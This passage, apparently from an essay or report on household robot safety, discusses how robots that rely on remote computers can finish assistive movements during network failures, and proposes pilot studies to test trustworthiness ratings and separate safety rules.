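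The last lesson may be even more important for household robots. Sinha and colleagues note that many robot models are too large to run entirely on the robot, so they depend on distant computers. A network failure could therefore affect every robot in a city while some of them are helping people stand. Each robot needs a way to finish that movement without a connection, and the manufacturer can test this by cutting the connection partway through.

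There is much less evidence for the newer proposals. Nobody has shown that robots at a higher trustworthiness level injure fewer people, or that separating safety rules from instructions prevents accidents in homes. Both ideas are plausible, and a pilot could test them. Assessors could assign levels to several robots before the pilot, then check whether the higher-rated ones caused fewer injuries and near misses per task. To test separate safety rules, half the robots could use the new design and half the old one, with staff present to step in.
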